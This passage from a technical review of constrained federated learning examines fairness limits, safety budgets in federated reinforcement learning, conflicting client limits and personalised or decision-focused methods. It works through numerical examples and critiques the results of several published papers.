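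1/2 ± ( λ/(2c_k) + μ_i/(2c_{k,i}) ),

with a plus sign for one group and a minus sign for the other. Here c_k is the share of all people who are in group k, and c_{k,i} is the share who are in group k and at client i. The number λ enforces the pooled limit and is the same everywhere, while μ_i enforces client i's own limit. Both can be positive or negative, and each is zero if its limit doesn't bind.

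Suppose the groups are equally large and client i has 10% of all people from each group. With λ = 0.05 and μ_i = 0.01, the cut-offs are 0.60 for one group and 0.40 for the other. The formula moves the cut-off further for a group with fewer people at the client. If the client instead had 2% of all people from one group and 18% from the other, μ_i = 0.004 would move the first group's cut-off by 0.10 and the second's by 0.01. Adjusting the smaller group's cut-off more keeps the number of errors low, but it means the local minority bears most of the adjustment.

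After ordinary federated training, the clients find λ and the μ_i by solving a convex problem on held-out data. Each client keeps its μ_i private and sends the server only a proposed change to λ. The server also needs the groups' total sizes, which secure aggregation can provide. About ten rounds were enough in the tests. The classifier is provably optimal only if the probabilities are exact, and real models estimate them.

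The main experiment trained logistic regression on the Adult data, with women and men split unevenly across five clients (α = 0.5). Both the pooled gap and each client's gap were limited to 1 percentage point. FCFL, the method of Cui and colleagues, targets fairness within each client, while FedFB and FairFed target fairness on the pooled data. The table gives demographic parity gaps in percentage points.

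| Method | Accuracy | Pooled gap | Largest client gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 83.8% | 17.6 | 19.2 |
| FedFB | 81.6% | 7.7 | 11.7 |
| FairFed | 80.8% | 9.6 | 14.2 |
| FCFL | 81.7% | 14.8 | 8.3 |
| LoGoFair | 82.1% | 2.0 | 4.9 |

LoGoFair was more accurate and fairer than the three other fairness methods on both measures. Some of this advantage probably comes from its separate cut-off for each group at each client, since the other methods give every client the same model. To apply these cut-offs, a client must know each person's group when it makes a decision, as well as during training. An organisation that may not use race or sex in individual decisions therefore can't use this method.

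### Adding noise to group membership

When clients are unwilling to use true group membership even in training, *FedPF* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has each client randomly change some of the group labels before it trains. With two groups, a label stays correct with probability e^ρ/(1 + e^ρ), where ρ is the privacy budget. A smaller budget means more noise and stronger privacy. The clients then minimise their loss under a fairness limit and send their models and multipliers, but not the labels, to the server, which adjusts the multipliers.

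The noise also makes the gap between groups look smaller. If the groups are equally large, the gap measured with noisy labels is the true gap times (e^ρ − 1)/(e^ρ + 1). A true gap of 20 points appears as 9.2 points when ρ = 1 and as 1.0 point when ρ = 0.1, and it would pass a 5-point limit whenever ρ is below about 0.51. Since the clients know how often labels change, they could correct for this by dividing the measured gap by the same factor. But at ρ = 0.1, this would multiply both the measured gap and any sampling error in it by 20.

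The theory bounds the model's extra prediction error, and one term in the bound quadruples when the privacy budget is halved. The bound doesn't guarantee that the model is fair to the true groups. The privacy protection is also weaker than the budget suggests. The algorithm changes the labels afresh for each batch, so a person's total privacy loss grows with every pass over the data. Changing the labels once and reusing them would prevent this.

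Sun and colleagues ran their experiments on six Raspberry Pi computers, with a laptop as the server. On the Adult data, with age as the protected attribute, they compared FedPF with federated averaging and three other methods, all modified to account for fairness. The table gives gaps in percentage points.

| Privacy budget | FedPF accuracy | FedPF gap | Smallest gap among the others |
|---|---|---|---|
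| 0.01 | 84.2% | 71.1 | 65.6 |
| 0.1 | 83.7% | 71.5 | 66.7 |
| 1 | 83.8% | 69.0 | 74.5 |
| 10 | 84.1% | 39.6 | 78.3 |
| 100 | 84.5% | 36.8 | 82.7 |

According to the abstract, FedPF had the lowest discrimination even under strict privacy, but it came second at the two strictest privacy budgets. With three runs per setting and standard deviations of around 20 points for many of the gaps, the differences at budgets of 1 and below could easily be chance. FedPF's advantage appears only when the labels are almost always correct, as the formula for the measured gap suggests. Even then a gap of 37 points remains, so the experiment gives little support for enforcing a strict limit with noisy labels.

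### One-group clients, small groups and new people

If a client has members of only one group, its own gap is undefined, so FedFair can't compute its D_i. FairFed replaces Δ_i with the difference between the client's accuracy and the overall accuracy, which is a poor measure of fairness. LoGoFair's formula would divide by zero, so such a client can't have a local limit. Pooled sums still work because the client adds nothing to the other group's total.

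Training remains difficult even with pooled sums. Suppose one client has only group p, another has only group u, and the gap favours p. The first client can reduce the gap by lowering all its predictions, and the second by raising all of its own. When each client takes a single local step, these opposing changes largely cancel and the remaining update moves the shared model in the right direction, but client drift can distort that update when clients take many local steps.

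A fairness limit is hard to verify when groups are small. If acceptance rates are near 50%, measuring the gap between two groups to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 4,800 people from each group. A client with 100 people from each can measure its gap only to within about 14 points, so it can't tell whether it meets a 5-point limit.

A model can also meet a fairness limit on the data used to enforce it but break it for new people. With limits of 1 point, LoGoFair had test gaps of 2.0 points overall and 4.9 at the worst client. On the Adult data, the local gap also grew slightly as the number of clients rose from two to 50 and each client had fewer people for setting its cut-offs. One remedy is to enforce a stricter limit than the one required. When Zhang and colleagues tightened both limits from 4 points to zero, the pooled test gap fell from 5.2 points to 0.4, and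 accuracy fell by 0.8 points. The worst client's gap fell only from 6.7 points to 4.4.

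## How are safety limits enforced in federated reinforcement learning?

A hospital can safely check a classifier against a limit by running it on stored records. But when the clients are robots or battery controllers, the model is a policy that chooses actions, and a client can measure a policy's cost only by letting it act. In the constrained Markov decision process described earlier, f_i is the negative of client i's expected reward, and g_i is its expected cost minus its budget d_i.

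Each new policy visits different states, so episodes from an earlier policy are a poor guide to the current policy's expected cost. Cost estimates can also be very noisy when harm is rare. Suppose a robot falls in one episode out of 100 and each fall has a cost of 100, so the expected cost per episode is 1. If the limit is 0.5, this policy's expected cost is twice the limit. But if four clients run eight episodes each, there is a 72% chance that no robot falls, and the server then estimates the cost at zero.

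The budget also applies to an average over episodes, so a budget of 30 unsafe steps allows a policy that takes none in four episodes out of five and 150 in the fifth.

### Different budgets or different costs

In the simplest case, all clients face the same task and measure the same cost but have different budgets. If c(w) is the shared expected cost and d_i is client i's budget, then g_i(w) = c(w) − d_i. The average constraint requires c(w) to be at most the mean budget, and the every-client constraint requires it to be at most the smallest budget. The server can collect the budgets once and then enforce a single limit, so it doesn't need a multiplier for each client.

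The problem is harder when clients measure different costs. One warehouse robot may record near-collisions with people, while another records when its motors overheat. Neither robot has the data to check whether the shared policy meets the other's limit, and reducing one cost may increase the other. Clients can also measure the same cost in different surroundings, and a walking policy that is safe on carpet may not be safe on ice.

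### When each client observes only one cost

In *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Constraint Heterogeneity*, Jin, Zhang and Zhang (2024) study clients that share the same environment and reward but measure different costs. Client i observes only cost i, perhaps because monitoring is expensive. The aim is one policy that keeps every cost within its budget.

The Lagrangian for this problem is f(w) + Σ λ_i g_i(w), where f is the shared loss. No client can compute it, but it splits into n parts that the clients can compute separately:

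L_i(w) = f(w)/n + λ_i g_i(w).

One round runs as follows.

1. The server sends out the policy.
2. Each client runs the policy, estimates its reward and its own cost, and takes a gradient step on L_i. It also raises λ_i if the cost is over budget and lowers it otherwise.
3. The client repeats this E times, collecting new episodes each time.
4. The server averages the clients' policies. Each client keeps its own multiplier.

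If each client takes one local step per round (E = 1), the average of the n clients' gradient steps is exactly 1/n of a step on the full Lagrangian, so the server's update accounts for all the constraints even though the server observes none of them. With more local steps, each client drifts towards policies that suit its own limit, regardless of the other clients' limits.

For example, suppose a policy has two parameters and the loss is (w_1 − 3)² + (w_2 − 3)². Client 1 observes the limit w_1 ≤ 1 and client 2 observes w_2 ≤ 1. The best policy is (1, 1), with both multipliers at 4. If training starts there and the multipliers stay fixed, five local steps with η = 0.1 take client 1 to (0.18, 1.82) and client 2 to (1.82, 0.18). The average is still (1, 1), which meets both limits, but during the round client 1 ran policies that exceeded client 2's limit by up to 0.69 and could not detect this.

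Jin and colleagues developed two versions. FedNPG uses natural policy gradients, which measure a step by how much it changes the policy's behaviour instead of its parameters. FedPPO is for neural networks and uses proximal policy optimisation, which limits how far each update can move the policy from the one that collected the data. In FedPPO, clients also share a network that predicts future rewards, but they don't share the networks that predict their own costs.

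Their guarantee covers FedNPG. If each client takes S = TE local steps in total and can choose between A actions, the expected shortfall in reward and the sum of the violations are both of order

nEA / (√S (1 − γ)³),

plus an error that more steps don't remove. This remaining error comes from estimating gradients with a limited number of episodes and from policies that can't represent the ideal updates. Doubling the number of clients means that four times as many steps are needed for the same bound. Jin and colleagues note that the bounds for a single learner that observes every cost also grow with the number of constraints. At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)³ is a million, so the bound is useful for seeing how the error scales but not for predicting its size.

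This proof uses the fact that expected reward and expected cost are both linear in how often a policy visits each state-action pair, so it doesn't require g_i to be convex in w. Multipliers therefore work as they do in a convex problem, provided that the parameters can represent almost any policy and that some policy meets every limit with some margin. A neural network of fixed size may not satisfy the first condition.

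FedNPG returns a policy picked at random from those that training produced, but its guarantee bounds only their average cost. If half the policies were 10 over budget and half were 10 under, the average would meet the limit, but the federation would have an even chance of deploying an unsafe policy. The analysis also assumes that every client takes part in every round. If a client is absent, its cost goes unmeasured.

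Jin and colleagues compared their methods with clients that trained alone and with a single learner that observed every cost. In their cart-pole task, two clients each incurred costs in a different set of narrow strips along the track, with a limit of 20 each. Clients that trained alone earned the maximum reward and met their own limit but broke the other one. FedPPO and the single learner also earned the maximum reward, and they met both limits. The pattern was the same for an inverted pendulum with continuous actions. In Acrobot, where a two-link arm must swing upwards, one client's cost counted pushes and the other's counted pulls within a certain range of angles. FedPPO again met both limits, with a reward close to the single learner's.

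Jin and colleagues tested FedNPG on small problems with a finite number of states. In one, the learner crosses a windy grid with three hazard zones, and each of three clients observes the cost of entering one zone. FedNPG met all three cost limits, with less variation between runs than the single learner. Each entry costs 10 and the budget is 1.5, so a policy can enter each zone about once in every seven episodes, although Jin and colleagues describe the limits as forbidding entry.

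These experiments show that clients can jointly meet limits that none could meet alone. But the experiments used at most four clients, all in identical environments, and the neural network tests averaged the policies after every batch of episodes. They therefore provide little evidence about larger federations or client drift.

### Training humanoids with Safe-EF

In *Safe-EF*, Islamov, As and Fatkhullin (2025) trained one policy for 16 simulated humanoid robots, each with slightly different ground friction and motor strength. A robot incurred a cost at every step in which any joint was outside a permitted range, and the budget applied to the average cost across robots.

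Safe-EF switches between loss and constraint gradients, as FedSGM does, and compresses the messages. Islamov and colleagues used it to train a policy with about 200,000 parameters. Each robot sent only the largest 10% of the entries in its update and added what it left out to later messages, a technique called error feedback. They compared Safe-EF with three baselines over five random seeds. Two of these, EF14 and EF21, use error feedback but don't enforce the safety limit. The third, Parallel-CRPO, enforces the limit by switching but doesn't compress its messages.

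Safe-EF met the safety limit but earned slightly less reward than EF14, which broke the limit. EF21 diverged, possibly because its theory requires smooth functions and the clipped objective used in training isn't smooth. Parallel-CRPO failed to converge when each robot could send only as much data as with Safe-EF. This last result shows the value of compression, not that Safe-EF enforces limits better, since both methods use the same switching rule.

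The comparison between Safe-EF and a primal-dual version that also used error feedback is more relevant to safety. The primal-dual version's results depended heavily on the starting multiplier, but with a starting value of 2 it did slightly better than Safe-EF. The advantage of switching was therefore that it needed less tuning.

Safe-EF also needed large batches. With 256 or 512 samples per evaluation, training failed with non-numeric values. It worked with 1,024 samples and improved with 2,048, but 4,096 brought no further gain. Islamov and colleagues link this to their theory, which requires accurate constraint estimates. But small batches can destabilise reinforcement learning even without constraints. Running EF14 with the same small batches would show which explanation is right.

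A repeat of the safety test used a cart-pole task in which the pole's mass and the motor's strength varied between clients. Each client sent only 1% of the entries in its update. Safe-EF again met the safety limit, with slightly less reward than EF14, which again broke the limit.

Because the limit applied to the average cost, neither test establishes that every robot was safe, including any humanoid on unusually slippery ground.

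### Cart-pole with different budgets

The FedSGM cart-pole experiment covers the simpler case, in which clients differ only in their budgets. In the January 2026 version of their paper, Upadhyay and colleagues used ten clients with budgets between 25 and 35 unsafe steps per episode, for an average limit of 30. After 500 rounds, the uncompressed federated policy averaged a reward of 199.4 out of 200 and a cost of 27.6 over five runs. A centralised policy had a reward of 198.2 and a cost of 33.2, which was above the limit.

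The federated policy met the average limit but not every client's budget. All clients face the same task, so the policy's cost of 27.6 steps per episode puts the client with a budget of 25 over its limit by 2.6 steps. If the ten budgets are evenly spaced, three clients are over their limits.

When clients sent only a quarter of the entries in their updates, the reward was 25.5. A client earns a reward of 1 for each step that the pole stays up, and each step adds at most 1 to the cost, so this policy's cost was at most 25.5. It met the average limit only because it dropped the pole quickly. Cost results are therefore informative only alongside the reward.

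The revised paper used four of the ten clients per round and three runs. Reward rose faster with momentum than with the direct constraint estimate, and even faster than in a version with full information. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest that noise encouraged the policy to explore, helping the cart leave its starting position, which is surrounded by forbidden zones. This is plausible, since the cart normally starts within 0.05 of the centre of the track, inside a forbidden zone that extends 0.1 either side of the centre. But with only three runs, the difference could be chance. Adding noise to the full-information version would test the explanation directly.

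Luo and colleagues also tested their softmax-weighted method, which aims to meet every client's limit, on a cart-pole task. When clients differ only in their budgets, the shared cost cancels out of the softmax weights, which then depend only on the budgets. For ten budgets evenly spaced from 25 to 35 and a sharpness of τ = 1, the method would limit the policy to about 25.5 unsafe steps, before any safety margin, instead of the unweighted average of 30. A server with access to the budgets could provide the same protection by enforcing the smallest one, so the softmax is more useful when clients' costs differ.

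### A limit on what clients do together

Some limits depend on the clients' combined behaviour. *Constraint-Aware Aggregation for Federated Reinforcement Learning in Microgrid Energy Coordination* (Haider and Mason, 2026) simulates five dairy farms that have batteries and share a power line with a capacity of 12 units. Each farm uses about 1.5 units and can charge its battery at up to 2. The total load is about 9.5 units if one farm charges at full power, but about 17.5 if all five do. A shared policy makes an overload more likely because all the farms face the same electricity price and will tend to charge at the same time.

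Each farm trains its policy with a reward that subtracts its energy bill and a share of a common penalty for overloading the line. Haider and Mason left this local training unchanged and varied how the server weights the farms' policies when it averages them. Their preferred rule scores each farm by

R_i − V_i,

where R_i is its average reward and V_i is its share of the overload, in proportion to the power it draws. A farm's weight is proportional to the difference between its score and the lowest score, so the worst farm has almost no influence in that round. CLIMB does the opposite and gives more weight to clients that exceed their limits. The reason for the difference is that CLIMB aims to improve the model for those clients, whereas Haider and Mason want to discard behaviour that overloads the line.

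The table shows the results after 30 rounds, averaged over five seeds. Rewards closer to zero are better. The last row is calculated from the published equations for demand and price.

| Rule | Reward | Violation per farm |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | −50.7 | 9.77 |
| Weight by low violation | −41.0 | 7.41 |
| Weight by reward and violation | −46.3 | 9.76 |
| Weight by reward | −27.8 | 4.04 |
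| Reward minus violation (preferred) | −16.1 | 0.90 |
| Batteries left idle | −16.7 | below 0.01 |

The preferred rule beat federated averaging in all five seeds. Haider and Mason also replaced the artificial demand with records from real farms, scaled to the simulator's range. With Finnish data, the rule reduced the average violation from 12.90 to 2.26, and with German data, it reduced it from 0.92 to almost zero.

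However, the improvement probably has little to do with measuring violations. The overload penalty in the reward is the same for every farm, so it cancels when the server compares scores. At any given moment, the difference between two farms' scores is then

(difference in power drawn) × (price + overload / total load).

The price is between 6 and 14. The second term in the brackets is only 0.09 for an overload of 1.2 units, and it is below 0.5 even at the highest possible load. The rule therefore mostly favours farms with low energy bills, much like weighting by reward alone. The difference between these two rules in the table may well be due to chance, since the violation under the reward rule had a standard deviation of 5.6 across seeds.

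A bigger problem, shown in the last row, is that farms that never used their batteries would have had almost the same reward as the best federated policy, with far fewer violations. One likely reason is that each farm trained for only 1,200 time steps, whereas Safe-EF used 500 million samples to train humanoids. Based on the published equations, the simulator also appears to let a farm keep drawing power from an empty battery, so a policy that always discharges would lower the farm's bill and never overload the line.

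The method also still requires sharing some sensitive information. Farms keep their detailed records private, but a coordinator must see how much power each one draws at every step to divide up the overload. The study shows that aggregation weights can strongly affect a shared limit, but showing that the method is useful for controlling batteries would require a harder simulation with longer training.

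### Policies are not convex

The proofs for Safe-EF, FedSGM and softmax-weighted switching all assume convex constraints, but a policy's expected cost is generally not convex in its parameters. Suppose a single parameter w controls how a robot steers near an obstacle. The robot passes on the left at w = −1, passes on the right at w = 1, and hits the obstacle at w = 0. If two clients return the safe policies −1 and 1, the server averages them to 0, which is unsafe.

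The same problem affects the final policy, because the switching guarantees apply to an average of the models from many loss rounds. Islamov and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover the tasks on which Safe-EF did well. So the evidence for these methods in reinforcement learning comes from experiments in simulators, with three to five runs per setting.

### Safety while the policy is still learning

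Policies used during training may be unsafe even if the final policy is safe. Multiplier and switching methods correct a policy only after they measure a violation. On the cart-pole task, Safe-EF exceeded its limit at first but met it quickly.

These violations do no damage in a simulator, but with real robots, unsafe steps would add up even under a policy that always stayed within its budget. In the revised FedSGM experiment, four clients each ran eight episodes per round to estimate the constraint, or 16,000 episodes over 500 rounds. If every episode had exactly the permitted 30 unsafe steps, the total would be 480,000, not counting the episodes used to compute gradients. Larger batches make the estimate more accurate but add to this total. None of these methods limits the total number of unsafe steps during training.

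Federated training adds a further risk, because the server's average is a new policy that no client has run. In the obstacle example, both clients tested their own policies and found them safe, but the averaged policy would cause a collision the first time it ran. A server could test each averaged policy in a simulator before sending it out. This would catch the collision if the simulator included the obstacle, but it could miss hazards that exist only in one client's surroundings.

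## What can be done when no shared model satisfies every client?

The methods so far look for a shared model that meets the limits. If clients' limits contradict each other, no such model exists. Suppose two clients both have the loss (w − 3)², with the constraints

g_1(w) = w − 1  and  g_2(w) = 3 − 2w.

Client 1 needs w ≤ 1 and client 2 needs w ≥ 1.5, so no w satisfies both. The average constraint, (2 − w)/2 ≤ 0, only requires w ≥ 2. A server that enforces the average will train smoothly to w = 3, which exceeds client 1's limit by 2, without detecting the conflict.

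### Signs of an impossible limit

If the server enforces every client's limit with a switching method, the constraint rounds never end. Suppose the server always steps to reduce the larger client violation, with step size η = 0.1. From w = 1.5, client 1's constraint moves the model to 1.4 and then to 1.3. Client 2 now has the larger violation, and its steeper constraint moves the model back to 1.5. This cycle repeats forever, and the loss has no influence on it.

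Upadhyay and colleagues assume that a feasible model exists, which rules this case out. A loose tolerance can hide the conflict between clients. At w = 4/3, both clients exceed their limits by 1/3, and no model can make the larger of the two excesses smaller. A switching method with a tolerance above 1/3 would find models that it accepts, even though none meets both limits.

In a multiplier method, the multipliers keep growing while the model barely changes. The table shows the augmented Lagrangian method with μ = 2, with the minimisation solved exactly at each iteration.

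| Repetition | w | λ_1 | λ_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.500 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.417 | 3.83 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1.403 | 4.64 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 1.400 | 5.44 | 1.12 |

The model settles at 1.4, but λ_1 keeps growing by 0.8 per repetition and λ_2 by 0.4. The federated method of He and colleagues stops when the multipliers barely change, so here it would never stop.

Andrews, Carpentier and Taylor (2025) proved in *Augmented Lagrangian methods for infeasible convex optimization problems and diverging proximal-point algorithms* that convex problems generally follow this pattern. The method approaches the solution of what they call the "closest feasible problem", which is the model with the lowest loss among those with the smallest sum of squared violations. In the example, the sum (w − 1)² + (3 − 2w)² is lowest at w = 1.4, where the violations are 0.4 and 0.2. The result assumes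 that moving the model far enough in any direction raises the loss or at least one constraint function.

*The Augmented Lagrangian Method Can Approximately Solve Convex Optimization* (2021) explains why the multipliers do not converge. If we relax the limits by the smallest amounts that let some model satisfy them all, the set of correct multipliers is unbounded. In the example, relaxing the limits by 0.4 and 0.2 makes w = 1.4 the only feasible model, and any non-negative λ_1 and λ_2 that satisfy λ_1 = 3.2 + 2λ_2 are then correct multipliers.

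The multipliers' growth rates can be used to test whether the limits conflict, although growth alone doesn't prove that they do. Here λ_1 grows twice as fast as λ_2, and 2g_1(w) + g_2(w) = 1 for every w. A model that met both limits would make this sum at most zero, so no such model exists. More generally, the server can use ordinary federated training to minimise the sum of the constraints, weighted by their multipliers' growth rates. If the minimum is above zero, the limits conflict. With neural networks, training may miss the minimum, so a positive result suggests a conflict but doesn't prove it.

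### Loosening limits at a price

One remedy is to relax the limits, but by how much? Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, loosen each limit until the benefit of loosening it further no longer exceeds the cost. Let u_i ≥ 0 be the amount by which client i's limit is relaxed, and let P(u) be the lowest average loss of any model with g_i(w) ≤ u_i for every client. The user chooses a cost h(u) that rises with every u_i. At the "resilient equilibrium",

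−∂P/∂u_i = ∂h/∂u_i for every client.

The left side is client i's multiplier. If h is strictly convex and P is convex, exactly one equilibrium exists.

Suppose the penalty for loosening the limits in the example is u_1² + u_2². Once client 1's limit is loose enough for some model to meet both limits, the best model is w = 1 + u_1, with a loss of (u_1 − 2)². Loosening client 1's limit further lowers the loss at the rate 2(2 − u_1) and raises the penalty at the rate 2u_1. The rates are equal at u_1 = 1, which gives w = 2, so client 2's limit doesn't need to be loosened.

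This relaxation is larger than the conflict requires, since u_1 = 0.5 would already allow w = 1.5. The method balances constraint violations against loss instead of choosing the smallest relaxation that resolves the conflict. Multiplying the cost by a factor a changes the result as follows.

| a | w | u_1 | u_2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
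| 3 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 2.46 |
| Very large | 1.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.56 |

The equilibrium is also the solution of a single problem:

minimise F(w) + h(u)  subject to  g_i(w) ≤ u_i for every client.

Since h increases with every relaxation, the best u_i is client i's violation, max(0, g_i(w)). Resilient learning therefore has the same optimum as a penalty method that adds h, evaluated at the violations, to the objective. When h is quadratic, this is the squared penalty from the section on penalties, which leaves some violation even when the limits are compatible. The resilient formulation makes the trade-off easier to discuss, because people can talk about how much loosening a limit should count against the model instead of an abstract penalty weight.

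The formulation also leads to a stable multiplier method. Each client keeps its own u_i and λ_i and updates them by

u_i ← max(0, u_i − η_u(∂h/∂u_i − λ_i)),

λ_i ← max(0, λ_i + κ(g_i(w) − u_i)).

u_i grows with λ_i until the relaxed limit can be met and the multiplier stops rising. In the example, the multipliers settle at 2 and 0. *Feasible Learning* shows that a quadratic penalty (c/2)‖u‖² is equivalent to subtracting ‖λ‖²/(2c) from the Lagrangian, which pulls each multiplier towards zero. FedFair shrinks its multipliers in each round, which works in the same way.

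Hounie and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They used CLIMB's limit, set here so that each client's loss could be at most 0.1 above the average. All 100 clients took part in each of 500 rounds. The researchers made three of the ten classes rare by keeping only 10% or 20% of their training images. The table compares the strict and relaxed limits. The gap is the difference in test accuracy between the best and worst clients, in percentage points.

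| Dataset, share kept | Mean accuracy, strict | Mean accuracy, relaxed | Gap, strict | Gap, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 81.5% | 81.5% | 35.8 | 46.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 82.4% | 82.6% | 32.0 | 41.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 28.6 | 50.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20% | 93.8% | 94.4% | 28.6 | 45.8 |

Relaxing the limits barely changed mean accuracy but considerably widened the gap between clients. Hounie and colleagues ranked the clients by accuracy under each method and compared accuracies at the same rank. Accuracy was higher with relaxed limits at 77% to 94% of the ranks, by at most 4.8 points, but at one rank it was 23.3 points lower. The largest relaxations went to clients with many images from the rare classes, the clients CLIMB was meant to protect.

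The choice of cost function also affects the results. When the cost depended only on the largest relaxation, the gap on Fashion-MNIST with 10% kept was 28.1 points and mean accuracy was 92.7%, almost the same as with strict limits.

A shared model can meet CLIMB's limit in this experiment. One that gives all ten classes equal probability does so because it has the same loss at every client, although it is useless as a classifier. The results therefore show what relaxation does to demanding limits, but not how well it resolves a conflict in which no shared model can satisfy every client.

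### Giving each client its own model

If each client's limit concerns only its own use of the model, the clients don't need to share one. Ebrahimi, Burbano and Yousefian (2026), in *A Locally Penalized Cross-Estimate Federated Method with Guarantees for Constrained Personalized Learning*, give each client a model w_i and a private set X_i of allowed models. With w̄ for the average of the n models, they solve

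minimise (1/n) Σ [ f_i(w̄) + (σ_i/2)‖w_i − w̄‖² ]  subject to  w_i in X_i for every client.

The coupling strength σ_i controls how closely client i's model must follow the average. The sets X_i don't need to overlap. In the example, setting both coupling strengths to 2 gives w_1 = 1 and w_2 = 3, so both clients meet their limits.

Each client's loss depends on w̄, and therefore on models that other clients hold. The PCE-FedAvg algorithm handles this by giving every client a copy of all n models. A client's copies of the other clients' models are called its "cross-estimates".

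1. The server sends all n models to every client.
2. Each client averages its n copies and computes the gradient of its loss at that average. It uses this gradient and the coupling term to update all the copies.
3. In the same step, the client moves its own model, but not its cross-estimates, towards the nearest point of X_i. The penalty weight ρ sets the strength of this correction.
4. After E steps, the client returns all n copies. The server averages the copies of client 1's model, then the copies of client 2's model, and so on, without ever merging different clients' models.

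Because the penalty is quadratic, it leaves client 1 in the example over its limit by 4/(2 + ρ). Ebrahimi and colleagues set ρ = √R, where R is the number of rounds, so this violation would be 0.33 for 100 rounds and 0.04 for 10,000.

For smooth convex losses and convex sets, they prove that the expected gap in the objective is at most ε after on the order of 1/ε² rounds, and that the expected squared violation at each client is at most ε after on the order of 1/ε rounds. Making either the gap or the violation ten times smaller therefore takes about 100 times as many rounds. The proof assumes that every client participates in every round, and some terms in the bounds grow with the fourth power of E.

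The experiments trained linear classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, with ten clients. Each client had a different cap on the sum of the absolute values of its model's parameters. PCE-FedAvg was compared with three shared-model baselines: federated averaging, SCAFFOLD and FedProx, which penalises local models for moving away from the server's model. All four methods used the same penalty for breaking the caps. On both datasets, PCE-FedAvg brought the violations close to zero at the three clients whose results were reported, while the baselines' violations levelled off above zero or grew. The four methods had similar objective values.

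Ebrahimi and colleagues then varied the label skew on MNIST and tracked one client's violation. With α = 100, where clients' data were nearly alike, all the methods brought the violation to zero. At a medium skew, the baselines' violations settled above zero. With α = 0.005, where most clients held little more than a single class, the baselines' violations were still growing when the runs ended. PCE-FedAvg brought the violation almost to zero in all three cases.

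The starting point and penalty weight were the same throughout, so this is unusually direct evidence that differences between clients' data can cause violations. But it doesn't show that separate models were necessary, because any model that meets the smallest cap also meets the other nine. The server could have enforced the smallest cap with little computation by projecting the averaged model. This projected model would have been a stronger baseline, although the smallest cap might have raised the loss for clients with looser caps.

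Another weakness of the objective is that it measures losses at w̄, a model that no client uses. In the example, with a coupling strength of σ = 0.5, client 2's model is 4.2, although its own loss is lowest at 3. Client 1 can't go above 1, so training pushes client 2 past its own optimum to bring the average closer to 3. Setting σ = 2 avoids this only because, for these losses, the objective then equals the average of the clients' losses at their own models. With that setting, each client would reach the same result by training alone, so the example doesn't show a benefit from federation. The reported results include the objective and the violations, but not the accuracy of each client's own model.

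Sending n models to each of n clients is practical for ten hospitals but not for thousands of phones. With 1,000 clients and a model with a million parameters, each client would store and send a billion numbers. But under the published update rules, each local step changes all of a client's cross-estimates by the same amount. A client could therefore work with only its own model and the average, and return one change for its own model and one for all the others. This would also improve privacy, because at present client 2 in the example would receive client 1's model every round and could infer client 1's limit as that model settled near 1.

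### Leaving limits to each client's decisions

Some limits apply to what a client does with a prediction, not to the model that makes it. Two warehouses can share a demand forecast even if one has room for 100 pallets and the other for 1,000. In *Decision-Focused Federated Learning Under Heterogeneous Objectives and Constraints* (Ziliaskopoulos and Vinel, 2026), a shared model predicts a list of costs ĉ, and client i then chooses the decision z in its own feasible set S_i that minimises ĉ·z. A bad prediction can lead the client to a decision with a higher cost, but not to one outside S_i, provided that the client knows S_i when it decides.

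In the running example, a shared model could predict the target value 3. Client 1 would then choose the closest value it is allowed, which is 1, and client 2 would choose 3. (The theory covers only costs that are linear in the decision, so this illustrates the idea, not the theorems.)

Training aims to reduce regret, which is the extra cost of a decision based on the prediction compared with the best decision in hindsight. Regret can jump when a small change in ĉ changes the decision, so clients train on a convex substitute called the SPO+ loss. With z_i for client i's best decision under its true costs c_i, this loss is

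ℓ_i(ĉ) = max over z in S_i of (c_i − 2ĉ)·z  +  2ĉ·z_i − c_i·z_i.

Ziliaskopoulos and Vinel bound how much this loss can differ between two clients that receive the same prediction:

|ℓ_i(ĉ) − ℓ_j(ĉ)| ≤ 2‖ĉ‖(δ + D) + D_i‖c_i − c_j‖ + δ(‖c_j − 2ĉ‖ + ‖c_j‖).

D_i is the diameter of S_i, and D is the smaller of the two clients' diameters. The shape distance δ measures how far apart the two feasible sets remain after shifting one to match the other as closely as possible. The bound also holds with i and j swapped in the last two terms.

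The term 2‖ĉ‖D remains even when the clients have the same feasible set and almost the same costs. Suppose each client must buy one unit from one of two suppliers. If client 1 faces prices of 1.00 and 1.01 and client 2 faces 1.01 and 1.00, their best decisions are opposite. The SPO+ loss contains the product of ĉ and the best decision, so it can differ greatly between the two clients, but their regrets differ by at most 0.01, the cost of choosing the wrong supplier. The large term therefore comes from using SPO+ as a substitute for regret, but it still matters because clients train on SPO+.

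The bound is tighter if the feasible sets have curved boundaries. If each set is an intersection of balls of radius r, the factor δ + D becomes

r‖c_i/‖c_i‖ − c_j/‖c_j‖‖ + δ + 2√(rδ),

which vanishes as the clients become alike. For sets of radius 1 and diameter 2, with δ = 0.01 and costs that point in the same direction, the factor falls from 2.01 to 0.21.

These bounds allow a comparison of training together and training alone. Let A_j be the error bound from client j's limited data, A the smaller error bound from the pooled data, and Δ_j the largest possible difference between client j's expected loss and the federation's average. Client j's excess loss is at most 2A_j with a local model and at most 2A + 2Δ_j with the shared one. Federation has the better guarantee for client j if Δ_j < A_j − A. Since both guarantees are upper bounds, this condition doesn't determine which model will do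 better.

Ziliaskopoulos and Vinel also tried a compromise in which each client mixes its local model's predictions with the shared model's. The client sets aside 20% of its data to choose the mixing weight. They simulated 20 clients on two tasks. The first was to fill a knapsack within a budget, which gives a feasible set with corners. The second was to choose investments under a diversification limit, which gives a curved feasible set. The table shows regret as a percentage.

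| Task | Measure | Local | Shared | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | Mean | 1.21 | 1.37 | 0.77 |
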